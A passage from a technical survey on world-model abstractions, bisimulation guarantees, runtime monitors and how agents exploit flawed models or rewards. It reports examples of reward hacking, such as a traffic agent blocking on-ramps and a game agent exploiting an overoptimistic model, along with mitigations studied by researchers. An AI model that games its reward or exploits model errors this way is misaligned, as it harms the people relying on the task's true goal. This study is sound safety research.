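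Their construction can handle the robot's vase without splitting the clean block because its coarse states also record the last transition. "Clean, after fast cleaning" represents an even mixture of intact and broken vases, while "clean, after careful cleaning" represents only intact ones. Averaging the intended value over each mixture gives the correct values of 0.5 for fast cleaning and 0.8 for careful cleaning. Averaging would also give the correct results for any other value defined on the three outcomes.

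This works because the run ends after the robot cleans. If it continued and the broken vase stayed broken, the two clean states would lead to different next states, and the model would have to separate them. The model can leave out only facts that have no effect on the next concrete state. If a wall's colour differs between states and persists from one step to the next, the model has to include it, whether or not anyone cares about it.

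If every possible value must be a function of the current coarse state, no two states can be merged, because some value gives one of them 1 and the other 0. Le Lan and colleagues describe the two extremes in terms of distances between states. If all distinct states are at distance 1 from each other, every value is continuous, meaning that states close enough together have nearly equal values. If they are all at distance 0, only constant values are continuous.

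A designer can still preserve a chosen list of values. Ten yes-or-no values divide the states into at most 1,024 blocks, and an algorithm like Dean and Givan's can then split these further until, for each action, all states in a block have the same probability of moving to any given block. Every function of the listed values then transfers exactly, including trade-offs that people have not yet settled. With "clean" and "vase intact" on the list, for example, the designer can decide later how bad a broken vase is. But if the list leaves out whether the robot frightens the cat, a block may contain both states where it does and states where it doesn't, and no check inside the coarse model will reveal this.

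## Can a model learned from data be shown to track its environment?

Galois connections and bisimulation metrics both compare two fully specified models. An environment comes with no such specification, so an engineer has to estimate its transition probabilities from a record of an agent acting in it. Because no finite record determines those probabilities exactly, a guarantee for a learned model can only bound the model's error with high probability.

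### A coarse model made of bits

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, proved a guarantee of this kind for bisimulation distances. They start from a policy that an agent has already learned in a continuous environment, such as a simulated cart that balances a pole. They run the policy, record the states, actions and rewards, and train an autoencoder on the record. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input into a short code and reconstruct the input from that code. Here the code is a string of bits and each possible string is one coarse state, so 9 bits give 512 coarse states.

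Training produces an abstraction map φ, a coarse MDP and a "distilled" policy that imitates the original one but chooses its actions from the coarse state alone. Because the coarse MDP is finite and explicit, ordinary verification software can compute how often the distilled policy fails in it.

Some of the bits hold labels, such as "unsafe angle". The designer supplies the labels for every observed state and φ copies them into the code, so two states with different labels never share a block. With a label for "vase intact", the cleaning robot's model would never put a state where the vase is intact in the same block as one where it is broken. But the robot would need a reliable way to detect whether the vase was intact in every state it visits.

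### From prediction errors to a distance

The guarantee rests on two average errors, one for rewards and one for transitions:

L_R = E |R(s, a) − R̂(φ(s), a)|

L_T = E TV(φT(s, a), T̂(φ(s), a))

The hats mark the coarse model's rewards and probabilities, and φT(s, a) is the true distribution of the next coarse state. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Both averages are over the states and actions that occur in the long run when the distilled policy acts in the environment.

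A short argument turns L_T into a bound on a bisimulation distance for that one policy. We count only differences in labels, now or later, on a scale where no distance exceeds 1. Let D be the average distance between a visited state s and its coarse state φ(s). The two have the same labels now, so any distance between them comes from what happens next. By the triangle inequality, the distance one step later has two parts. The first is the distance from the real next state to its own coarse state, which is D on average. The second is the distance from that coarse state to the one the model predicts, which is at most L_T on average. Discounting by one step gives

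D ≤ γ(D + L_T), and so D ≤ γL_T / (1 − γ)

When the distance also counts rewards, the bound becomes (L_R + γL_T)/(1 − γ).

The first part equals D only because, under the policy that produced the data, the next state has the same distribution as the current one in the long run. Under any other policy, the average error could be different, and the argument no longer applies.

### Estimating the errors from one run

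Measuring L_T directly would take many next states from exactly the same state and action, and most environments can't be reset that precisely. Delgrange and colleagues use an upper bound that needs only one next state. For each observed step, they compute

1 − T̂(φ(s′) | φ(s), a)

which is 1 minus the probability that the coarse model gave to what happened. They then average over the steps. To get this average and the one for rewards within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe ln(4/δ)/(2ε²) steps. With the settings from their experiments, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, this is about 33,400 steps, however many states the environment has. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is for independent samples. Consecutive steps of one run are correlated, so in practice an engineer should space the samples out or collect more of them.

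However, the score also penalises randomness. A perfect model of fast cleaning gives each outcome, vase intact or broken, a probability of 0.5, so it scores 0.5 even though its true transition error is 0. Merging states creates more randomness. If a cart always rolls steadily through a block and out the other side, the coarse model can only give a probability of leaving the block at each step.

Bounding the error in returns takes far more data than bounding the average errors. The theory scales rewards to between −½ and ½, so at γ = 0.99 returns lie between −50 and 50. Estimating the bound on this error to within 0.5, again with δ = 0.005, can take up to about 340 million steps.

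### What the experiments guarantee

The first version of the method was hard to train because the encoder tended to ignore its input. On the pole-balancing task, it ended up using only two coarse states. Delgrange and colleagues prevented this by replaying experiences with rare codes more often. The training also minimised a stand-in for the two errors rather than the errors themselves.

*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) puts the errors directly into the training objective, which made distillation up to ten times faster. Its model also predicts the bits in order, each one depending on those before it, whereas the earlier model predicted each bit separately. Suppose a room always ends up either clean with a broken vase or dirty with an intact one, with equal chances. Separate predictions would give each of the four combinations a probability of ¼, including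 the two that never happen.

The table shows their results at γ = 0.99. The fourth column gives γL_T/(1 − γ), computed from the estimated transition error, and the last compares the distilled policy's return from the starting state in the environment with its return in the coarse model.

| Task | Coarse states | Estimated transition error | Bound on average distance (largest possible distance: 1) | Measured gap in return |
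|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 512 | 0.40 | 39.6 | 3.7 |
| Drive an underpowered car up a hill | 1,024 | 0.38 | 37.9 | 2.8 |
| Swing up a two-part arm | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64.3 | 2.2 |
| Land a spacecraft | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13.0 | 0.04 |
| Swing up a pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53.4 | 4.3 |

The distance can't exceed 1, so a bound of 13 tells us nothing about it. The bound for the spacecraft would be informative only with a discount factor below about 0.88, and the bound for the two-part arm only with one below about 0.61. The 2021 paper describes its estimated errors, mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, as upper bounds on the average distance, but the theorem supports this only for discount factors up to ½. The true transition errors may well be smaller, since the estimates include randomness, but we can't tell from the estimates how much smaller.

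The measured gaps are much more encouraging, since none exceeds 5 on a scale with a range of 100. But they come from running the policy and comparing returns, which requires no theory of bisimulation, and they cover only one policy and one starting point.

Delgrange and colleagues also computed each distilled policy's probability of failing before the end of an episode, such as by dropping the pole. In the coarse model, this probability was about 3% for the pole and 7% for the spacecraft. These probabilities are discounted, so a failure a hundred steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one. The bounds in the table are too loose to show that the probabilities in the environment are similar.

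The guarantees also cover only the distilled policy, and people would rather use the original if the distilled one performs worse. On these tasks the distilled policies recovered the original performance. Policies that react strongly to small disturbances, as in some robotics simulations, were much harder to distil.

### An average can hide a dangerous state

Suppose the bound were tight and gave an average distance of 0.01. The robot would then spend at least 90% of its time in states whose distance to their coarse state is at most 0.1, but the model could be completely wrong about some of the states it visits in the remaining time. If the robot spends a share p of its time in some region, the average distance within that region is at most 0.01/p. For a staircase where the robot spends one time step in a thousand, this upper bound is 10, which is again uninformative.

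Delgrange and colleagues give a version of this bound for two states in the same block. It multiplies the average bound by 1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂), where ξ(s) is the share of time that the policy spends in state s. In a continuous environment, a single state usually has a share of zero, so the result is useful only for regions.

The transfer bound of Tao and colleagues uses the largest distance over all states. Sampling cannot estimate this maximum without further assumptions, because an unvisited state could be at any distance. One could assume that nearby states behave alike, but this often fails where safety matters most. For example, two positions a centimetre apart at the top of a staircase can lead to very different results.

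Actions that the policy never takes cause the same problem. If the robot always cleans carefully, its data contain no fast cleaning and no broken vases. A coarse model in which fast cleaning never breaks a vase would then have a measured error of 0 for fast cleaning, because there are no data to test it against. The certificate is valid for the careful policy, but it does not help a planner that uses the model to decide whether to clean faster.

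### How learned distances collapse

Another approach is to train an encoder so that the distances between its codes match a bisimulation metric. Deep Bisimulation for Control, which Amy Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, does this with the metric for the agent's current policy. It compares pairs of observations and adjusts their codes until the distance between the codes equals the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next codes. This is meant to make the agent ignore irrelevant details, such as the colour of the walls.

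Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, showed why this can fail when rewards are rare. If every state visited so far has earned the same reward, setting all distances to 0 solves the equation. The encoder can then give every observation the same code, which leaves the agent with nothing to learn from. For deterministic transitions and a metric that uses the agent's discount factor γ, they prove that the average distance between two visited states equals the average difference in their rewards divided by 1 − γ. Suppose one state in a thousand earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn nothing. At γ = 0.9, the average distance is about 0.02, while the largest possible distance is 10.

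The distances between codes can also grow without bound. The metric depends on predicted codes, and a learned predictor may place these further apart than any codes the encoder has produced. Training then spreads the encoder's codes to match, and the next predictions can then lie even further apart.

To stop the explosion, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong force all codes into a ball whose diameter is the largest distance the true metric allows. To prevent collapse, they reward the agent for reaching states it predicts badly, and they require the codes to contain enough information to recover which action the agent took between two observations.

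One test made rewards rare by shrinking the range of pole angles that earn them to 1% of its usual size, and also added random numbers to the observations. The original method struggled even without the random numbers. A standard algorithm that doesn't use bisimulation coped with the rare rewards but failed once enough random numbers were added, while the repaired method could solve the task with both changes. But the repairs keep distinctions that the task's reward doesn't require, so the learned distances no longer approximate the bisimulation metric for that reward alone.

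They also prove a bound on the error in returns, but it depends on worst-case errors over all states. At γ = 0.9, with the metric discounted at the same rate, the bound multiplies the transition error by 180. A transition error of 0.01 in even one state would then allow an error of 1.8 in the return, when the largest possible return is 10. Training measures only average errors on recorded data, so the bound cannot be calculated from those measurements. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also warn that removing details that seem irrelevant to a task could lead to unsafe decisions in situations the agent has not seen.

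### Learned distances in planning agents

More recent work adds these distances to agents that plan in a learned model. *Bisimulation Metric for Model Predictive Control* (Shimizu and Tomizuka, 2024) modifies TD-MPC, a planner that samples many action sequences, simulates them in its model and averages the best ones. TD-MPC trains its encoder only indirectly, through prediction errors. The modified version also applies a bisimulation loss to the encoder at every step, and otherwise keeps the same architecture and settings.

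In 26 simulated control tasks where the agents could observe the full state, TD-MPC often did well for about a million steps and then collapsed, while the modified agent did not collapse. The two performed similarly on ten tasks with camera images. When Shimizu and Tomizuka used driving videos as the image backgrounds in five tasks, the modified agent did better in all five. However, they had to search for a good weight for the new loss in each environment.

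Their theorem bounds the difference between returns in the original and encoded states. It assumes access to the true transition probabilities and rewards, and a policy that keeps improving until it is optimal. The bound also depends on the encoder's largest error over all pairs of states. The experiments are good evidence that the loss stabilises training and filters out distractions, but they don't establish that these assumptions hold for a trained agent.

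*JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to joint-embedding world models, which predict the codes of future images instead of the images themselves. It starts from DINO-WM, whose codes come from a large pretrained image network. These codes also describe the background, so a change of background can ruin the agent's plans. *JEPA-Bisim* adds a second encoder, trained with a bisimulation loss, that shrinks the code for each image patch from 384 numbers to 32.

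Toso and colleagues leave out the reward term so that one model can serve many tasks. But without rewards or labels, a bisimulation metric is zero everywhere. The distance between two codes must equal γ times the distance between the predicted next codes, so the largest distance D must satisfy D ≤ γD. Because γ is less than 1, D must be 0. Toso and colleagues recognise that their loss permits this collapse, and they prevent it by adding a term that forces the codes to vary. The term exempts the direction in which the pretrained codes vary most, because in their maze task that direction mainly reflects the background.

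What the model keeps therefore depends on this extra term and on the loss for predicting the next code, and neither refers to anything people value. A vase in a corner changes as little during a run as the wallpaper does. As long as the robot drives around the vase in the training data, it also has little effect on how the robot moves. An encoder designed to remove backgrounds may well remove the vase too.

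The results are good by the standard the method was built for. In a maze task with a familiar background, DINO-WM reached the goal in 80% of 50 trials and the new model in 78%. Under a strong colour gradient, DINO-WM's success rate fell by 40%, or by 22% if it had trained with random backgrounds, while the new model's rate didn't change. In a block-pushing task with only 1,000 training samples, the new model did worse than DINO-WM under familiar conditions (36% against 48%) but better on average across five visual changes (about 33% against 25%).

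Toso and colleagues also bound the difference in planning cost between two states. They state that if distances between codes match the metric to within ε, the costs differ by at most a constant times the number of steps times the distance between the states. The bound can't be right as stated when that distance is smaller than ε. Two states at distance 0 may have codes that are ε apart, and the planner's cost depends on the code, so their costs can differ while the bound is 0. A correct version needs a term for ε.

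### Comparing a simulator with a physical robot

In all of these tests, the environment was a simulation. Deng and Hanna instead compare a simulator with a real robot arm. They record 200 runs in which a person controls the arm, then replay the same actions in the simulator from the same starting positions. This gives about 6,000 pairs of matching segments. They then train an encoder to give the two segments in a pair similar codes, to predict the real reward from either segment, and to predict similar next codes for both.

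A policy trained only in the simulator then pushed a T-shaped block into place on the real table in 50% of attempts. The best alternative method succeeded in 42%, and a policy transferred without any alignment succeeded in 18%. These are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of up to 9 percentage points, so the lead over the best alternative is uncertain.

In a separate navigation test, the policy's score in the training simulator was a poor guide to its score in a second simulator. When the encoder aligned only the average predictions, the policy scored 0.51 in the first simulator and 0.13 in the second. When the encoder aligned the whole distributions, the policy scored 0.47 and 0.25.

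Pairing by time ignores whether the outcomes match, which matters for safety. A millimetre's difference can decide whether a gripper holds an object or drops it. If the simulated gripper holds a vase and the real one drops it, training still pulls the two codes together. Deng and Hanna call this signal "actively harmful" because it teaches the encoder to treat opposite outcomes as alike.

### The objection that proofs concern only models

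Smith objected that correctness proofs hold only relative to a model. James Fetzer made a related argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). We can prove what follows logically from a program's text, but running the program is a physical process, and whether the machine behaves as the axioms require is an empirical question. Fetzer concluded that no proof can make us certain of what a running program will do.

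The objection applies directly to the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal of Dalrymple and colleagues, because its guarantees are relative to a world model. The proposal's verifier checks each proof or probability bound, but even a flawless one cannot detect an error in the world model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded research in this direction through its Safeguarded AI programme.

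Sampling partly answers the objection. Delgrange and colleagues take their estimates from the environment itself, so their theorem combines a proof with measurements. Fetzer's conclusion still stands, because a measurement gives confidence, not certainty, but engineers accept this for bridges and aircraft. It is harder to determine how much confidence the data can support.

### How much data a safety certificate needs

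The over-approximations from abstract interpretation are easier to test than probabilities, because a single observed transition that the model rules out refutes it. Suppose we observe 300 independent runs of 1,000 steps each and find no such transition. We can then be 95% confident that at most 1% of runs contain one, because if more did, the chance of 300 clean runs would be below 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Any safety property we have proved of the coarse model then holds in at least 99% of runs, with the same confidence. This calculation doesn't need a discount factor or independent steps within a run.

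However, the same 300 runs could have tested the safety property directly, with the same result. The coarse model is useful when we want to check more properties without collecting new data, or when nobody could observe the property in the runs. If one failure in a million runs is too many, we need about three million clean runs, with or without a model.

All of this assumes that future runs resemble the recorded ones, with the same policy acting under the same conditions and sensors that report the labels correctly. An engineer can make these assumptions roughly true for a robot arm in a fenced-off cell. They are much less plausible for an AI system that deals with people, because people change their behaviour in response to the system. They can fail even for a purely physical system, such as the warning station at Thule. Data collected there while the moon was below the horizon would have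 contained no echoes from it, however many nights the recording covered.

### Monitoring the assumptions

If the assumptions may fail later, an engineer can keep checking them while the system runs. The score from the bound of Delgrange and colleagues could serve as a monitor, because it needs only the coarse model and the latest step. An alarm could go off when the score's recent average is 0.05 above its certified value. By Hoeffding's inequality, averaging over about 1,400 independent steps keeps the chance of a false alarm in any one check below 0.1%. The alarm would catch a gradual change, such as a wheel wearing out, but it would miss a single disastrous step, because one step moves the average by less than 0.001.

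The monitor could instead react to any single step to which the model assigns a very low probability. This is faster, but the alarm comes after the step has happened, so the system also needs a safe way to stop. The alarm also doesn't show which assumption has failed. At Thule, a large missile attack would also have been very improbable, so the monitor would have reacted in the same way to an attack and to the moon.

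Both monitors also measure prediction error only for the outcomes and rewards that the coarse model represents. If the cleaning robot uses the designer's original model and always cleans fast, both errors are 0 at every step, even though half of the runs end with a broken vase. If the model had a label for "vase intact" and predicted that the vase would survive, its transition error would be 0.5, and the monitor would quickly raise an alarm. But no amount of data can expose the mistake until someone thinks of the vase and gives the robot a way to detect it.

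## Does a small model error stay small when an agent optimises against it?

Model error measured under one policy reflects only the states that policy visits. A planner compares many policies and picks the one with the highest predicted return. That prediction may be high because the policy is good or because the model is wrong about it. The more policies the planner compares, the more chances it has to find an overestimate. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this problem model exploitation. In extreme cases, an agent finds plans that earn unrealistically high reward in the model but fail in the real environment.

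### How error grows with the planning horizon

The simulation lemma limits how far a policy's return in a model can be from its true return. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002, in work on how agents explore. It compares two MDPs with the same states, actions and discount factor γ, and with rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose that for every state and action, the rewards differ by at most ε_R, and the probabilities of the next state differ by at most δ in total variation distance. Then for every policy, the two returns differ by at most

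ε_R / (1 − γ) + γδ / (1 − γ)²

This has the same form as the bound derived earlier for blocks whose states nearly match. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that it is far too loose over long horizons. The usual proof allows the model to misplace a further δ of probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the two models still share. Both start in the same state, and at each step they keep at least 1 − δ of what they shared before, so after t steps they share at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. This gives the bound

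1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

No smaller bound is possible. Suppose a robot earns 1 at every step and stays where it is forever, but its model gives it a probability δ per step of falling into a state where it earns nothing. The model's error in the robot's return then equals the bound with ε_R = 0.

Discounting by γ is equivalent to ending the run with probability 1 − γ at each step, so 1/(1 − γ) is the average length of a run, or the horizon. The table shows the bounds for a model with correct rewards and a transition error of δ = 0.01:

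| Horizon | Largest possible return | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The same 1% error can distort the predicted return by up to 8% of the maximum at a horizon of 10, and by up to half of it at a horizon of 100. An agent that follows the model's best policy loses at most twice the tight bound on this distortion. At a horizon of 100, that allows a loss of 99.5 out of a maximum return of 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

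### Small errors still reverse rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* asks when a wrong transition model reverses the ranking of two policies, so that one has the higher return in the model and the other has the higher return in reality. Even a very accurate model can do this. Suppose the cleaning robot earns 1 for a clean room with the vase intact and 0 otherwise. Its model puts the success rate of careful cleaning at 0.79 instead of the true 0.8, and is right that fast cleaning succeeds half the time and that doing nothing achieves nothing. The model ranks these three actions correctly, but a policy can also choose between actions at random:

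| Policy | True return | Return in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean carefully 63% of the time, otherwise do nothing | 0.504 | 0.498 |
| Always clean fast | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that a reversed pair exists whenever three conditions hold:

- **Both models are non-trivial:** neither gives every policy the same return.
- **They are not equivalent:** they do not rank all policies in the same order.
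- **The policy set contains an open subset:** it includes some policy that gives every action a positive probability, along with all policies that differ from it by small enough changes in those probabilities.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other, then a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give a reversed pair. To avoid this, the two returns must increase fastest in the same direction at every policy in the open subset. But a return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so if the directions agree throughout a small region, they agree everywhere. The two models would then rank all policies identically, which the second condition rules out.

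The theorem applies even to good policies and to nearly deterministic ones, so reversals are not limited to erratic or poor policies that a good planner would never choose. The policies within any fixed distance ε of the best return contain an open subset, because returns change smoothly with the action probabilities. The policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state also contain one. If ε is measured in true returns, a reversal between two policies within ε of the best loses at most ε. But the planner has only the model's returns to work with, and a policy that is nearly optimal in the model may be much worse in reality.

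### Wrong transitions and wrong rewards

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* had already proved the corresponding theorem for rewards. If a policy set contains an open subset, any two non-trivial rewards that do not rank its policies identically will rank some pair in opposite orders. For rewards the proof is easier, because a return is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ_s,a R(s, a) · F^π(s, a)

where the visit count F^π(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that π takes action a in state s. A different reward changes only the weights. Different transitions change the visit counts themselves, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed a new proof, which also covers rewards.

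Randomised policies matter here too, because they can let an error in the reward reverse a ranking. In one example from Skalse and colleagues, people value a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the robot's reward leaves out the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this reward never reverses people's ranking. If it can also clean a room with some probability, cleaning the attic with probability 0.9 scores 0.9 and cleaning the kitchen for certain scores 0, although people value these at 0.9 and 1.

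For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward has a non-trivial alternative that ranks the policies differently but never reverses a pair. Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a condition that the original proof missed: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. They also show that transition models have no such guarantee. Their counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent earns 1 whenever its action matches the state. One policy always matches, one never does, and a third takes the same action in both states, so it matches in only one and its return lies between the other two. This order is the same under every transition model, so no alternative model ranks the policies differently.

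In this counterexample, changing the sign of the reward would reverse the ranking, but no change in the transitions would. A wrong reward, however, can reproduce any reversal that wrong transitions cause. If π is truly better than π′ but π′ scores higher in the model, we can keep the true transitions and set the reward for each state and action to the difference in visit counts, F^π′(s, a) − F^π(s, a). Then π′ beats π by the sum of the squares of these differences, which is positive.

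The original cleaning robot is a case of reward hacking, because its coarse model predicts cleanliness correctly but its reward is wrong. If people want only a clean room, the robot on the carpet is a case of model exploitation, because its reward is right but its model overestimates how well fast cleaning works.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly distinguishes flawed rewards, which designers fix by changing what they reward, from flawed learning environments, which they fix by removing bugs or adding constraints. It calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the environment together define the task. The robot could make the same mistake for either reason. If its reward included the vase but its model predicted that the vase always survives, it would still choose fast cleaning.

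A planner can also have a flawed objective even when its learned model predicts perfectly. Many planners score a plan by the distance between the model's codes for the predicted outcome and the goal. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that which of two goals is closer can differ between two models that both predict perfectly, because stretching the space of codes changes distances without affecting predictions. In the 100-step version of a task with two rooms and a doorway, a standard planner that minimised this distance succeeded 13% of the time. The same planner succeeded 73% of the time when it used a learned estimate of the remaining steps instead.

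### The safe horizon

Some reversals hardly matter. In the example with the success rate of 0.79, the wrong choice leaves the robot only 0.004 worse off. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore define a looser standard, under which a model is ε-exploitable if it rates some policy more than ε above another when the second is actually better by more than ε.

To see when this cannot happen, let B be the tight bound with correct rewards, and write J for true returns and Ĵ for returns in the model. Suppose the model ranks π above π′ by more than ε, and the truth is the reverse by more than ε. Adding the two gaps gives

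2ε < (Ĵ(π) − J(π)) + (J(π′) − Ĵ(π′)) ≤ 2B

So if B ≤ ε, no such pair exists. Solving B = ε for the horizon gives the safe horizon, the longest one at which a transition error of δ rules out reversals larger than ε:

H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2

For a tolerance of ε = 1, the most that an agent can earn in one step, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ:

| Largest transition error | Safe horizon |
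|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 |
| 0.0001 | 101 |

A horizon of 100 requires an error of at most 1/9,801, or about 0.0001. Planning ten times as far requires a model roughly a hundred times as accurate. This is partly because a tolerance of 1 becomes stricter as returns grow, falling from 9% of the largest return at a horizon of 11 to 1% at a horizon of 100. If we instead tolerate reversals of up to a tenth of the largest return, a horizon of 100 allows an error of about 0.0011, and the permitted error is roughly inversely proportional to the horizon.

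Within the safe horizon, an agent can still lose more than ε in true return. The definition counts a reversal only if the gap in the model's predicted returns and the opposite gap in true returns both exceed ε, so the model may still rank one policy slightly above another whose true return is more than ε higher. The simulation lemma limits this loss to 2B, which is at most 2ε.

The formula gives the worst case, and actual reversals can be much smaller. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compare pairs of small models at a horizon of 10, using policies that choose between two actions with probabilities that are the same in every state. For one pair with a transition error δ of 0.81, the largest reversal was 0.66, against a bound of 8.79. For another pair with an error of 0.64, the largest reversal was 4.35, against a bound of 8.52. The pair with the larger error had the smaller reversal, so δ alone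 is a poor guide to how exploitable a model is. δ is also a maximum over all states and actions, so sampling alone cannot establish it.

Engineers can respond to model error by shortening the agent's horizon, but then the agent ignores later effects. The robot whose wheels can jam on broken glass would clean fast if it looked only one day ahead, even though careful cleaning earns more over the two days.

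### Applying the theorems to a coarse model

These theorems compare models with the same states, but the safe horizon also applies to a coarse model, which has fewer states than the concrete one. Suppose that all states in a block earn the same reward, and that for each action their distributions over the next block differ by at most δ in total variation distance. When one coarse policy runs in both models, it makes the same choice in each as long as the concrete state lies in the current coarse state's block. We can then pair the models' random moves so that they enter the same block with probability at least 1 − δ. After t steps, the two runs have stayed in matching blocks with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. This is the quantity in Lobel and Parr's proof, so the same bound and safe horizon follow.

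The theorem about unavoidable reversals only partly carries over to coarse policies. A coarse policy must treat all states in a block alike, so if any block contains several states, even a tiny change can produce a policy that is not coarse. The coarse policies then contain no open subset of the concrete policies. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of infinite policy sets without an open subset, and the same simplification of the reward reverses a ranking in only one of them.

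The first step of the proof still works for coarse policies. If a small change to a coarse policy raises its return in the coarse model and lowers it in the concrete model, the original and changed policies form a reversed pair. Some coarse models have no reversed pairs, such as those whose blocks form an exact bisimulation for the intended reward.

### Experiments with agents trained inside learned models

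Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained an agent to control a team of five heroes in a battle game. The training took place entirely inside a learned model of the game, and Kieto then tested the agent in the real game against its built-in opponent. Each imagined run lasted up to 1,400 time steps, compared with the 15 to 20 typical for agents of this kind.

Training at first raised the agent to about 30 wins in 60 real games, but within four to six more updates it fell to between zero and eight. This happened repeatedly in two runs, and Kieto had to reset the agent nine times. Predicted reward did not reveal the collapse, and no other quantity measured inside the model correlated with real wins above 0.37 in absolute value. In the real game, kills and deaths both fell along with wins, with correlations above 0.8. The agent was learning to avoid fights, because the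 model overestimated the reward for safe activities and the reward function penalised deaths.

The model predicted about the right number of destroyed towers on the games in its training data, but 1.79 times the true number on games played by the final agent. Retraining the model on the agent's recent games reduced this to 1.16 times. Kieto also removed the penalty for deaths and added a penalty for straying from the policy that had done best so far in real games. The resulting agent won 70.2% of 600 new games on one of the game's two sides. It won none on the other side, but the built-in opponent also won none on that side when it played itself.

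To measure the effect of retraining the model alone, Kieto trained agents in frozen copies of the old and new models. The agents started with a 53% win rate in real games. Training in the new model raised it to 58.2%, while training in the old model made them slightly worse, at 49.0%. The experiment covers only one game and one opponent. The project used about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between versions of the agent.

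The same problem occurs in robotics. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies inside a video-generating model, where a grasp can succeed even though it would fail in reality. To limit this, they started some imagined runs close to the difficult part of a task, so that errors had fewer steps to build up, and retrained the model on runs from the improved policy. Average success on a set of simulated tasks rose from 40.5% to 69.5%, compared with 50.9% for an earlier method without these precautions. On the longest tasks, the earlier method stayed at 13.8%, while the new one reached 35.8%. The two methods also use different video models, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from preventing exploitation.

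Retraining helps because optimisation changes which states the agent visits. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) says, in a discussion of robot training, that a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits. In Kieto's game, every run without the penalty for straying collapsed, but these experiments don't establish how common exploitation is across tasks and models.

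### Pessimism about unfamiliar states

An agent can also avoid parts of the model that may be wrong. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe MOReL, a 2020 method that replaces highly uncertain transitions with a move to a state the agent can never leave. If that state gives little reward, plans that depend on unfamiliar transitions score poorly. This resembles planning by a lower bound, except that the pessimism applies to gaps in the data instead of differences inside a block. A robot that has only cleaned carefully would therefore keep doing so, even if its model wrongly predicted that fast cleaning was harmless.

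The method depends on recognising which predictions are uncertain. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate model to score how reliable each imagined run is before a robot policy learns from it. Sommer and Schilling take the simpler precaution of restricting the planner's actions to a range based on recorded demonstrations. Neither precaution helps with a mistake that does not show up in the data, such as the missing vase.

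### Staying close to a known policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) keep the agent near a base policy whose behaviour people already accept. They assume that the written reward and the true reward correlate (r > 0) over the states and actions that the base policy visits, but may differ by any amount elsewhere. They define reward hacking as optimising the written reward and getting less true reward than the base policy does.

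In one traffic simulation, people wanted short journeys, but the written reward was average speed. The two are closely related in ordinary driving. But an agent that optimised speed made its cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Let μ_π(s, a) be the share of discounted time that a policy π spends taking action a in state s. The χ² divergence measures how far this is from the base policy b:

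χ² = E_π[ μ_π(s, a) / μ_b(s, a) − 1 ]

If we measure the average gain in each reward in standard deviations under the base policy, the theorem is

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( written gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

Suppose r = 0.8, and the written reward is one standard deviation above average in half of the base policy's steps and one below in the other half. A new policy that spends all its time in the better half, in the same proportions as before, has a written gain of 1 and a χ² of 1. The theorem guarantees a true gain of at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. It gives no guarantee if the new policy spends any time in states that the base policy never visits.

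Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a penalty on the written reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and insulin in thousands:

| Task | Base policy | Written reward alone | With the penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
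| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the written reward alone led to reward hacking in every task, and adding the penalty prevented it. But these results use the penalty strength that worked best, and a designer who doesn't know the true reward could not choose it that way. Penalising differences in individual actions, as developers commonly do when training language models on human feedback, worked less well in these tasks. A small change in the insulin dose at each step can eventually take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

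Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this worst-case guarantee weak. They train the agent against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the written one. Their bound, in the same units, is

true gain ≥ r · written gain − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (written gain)²)

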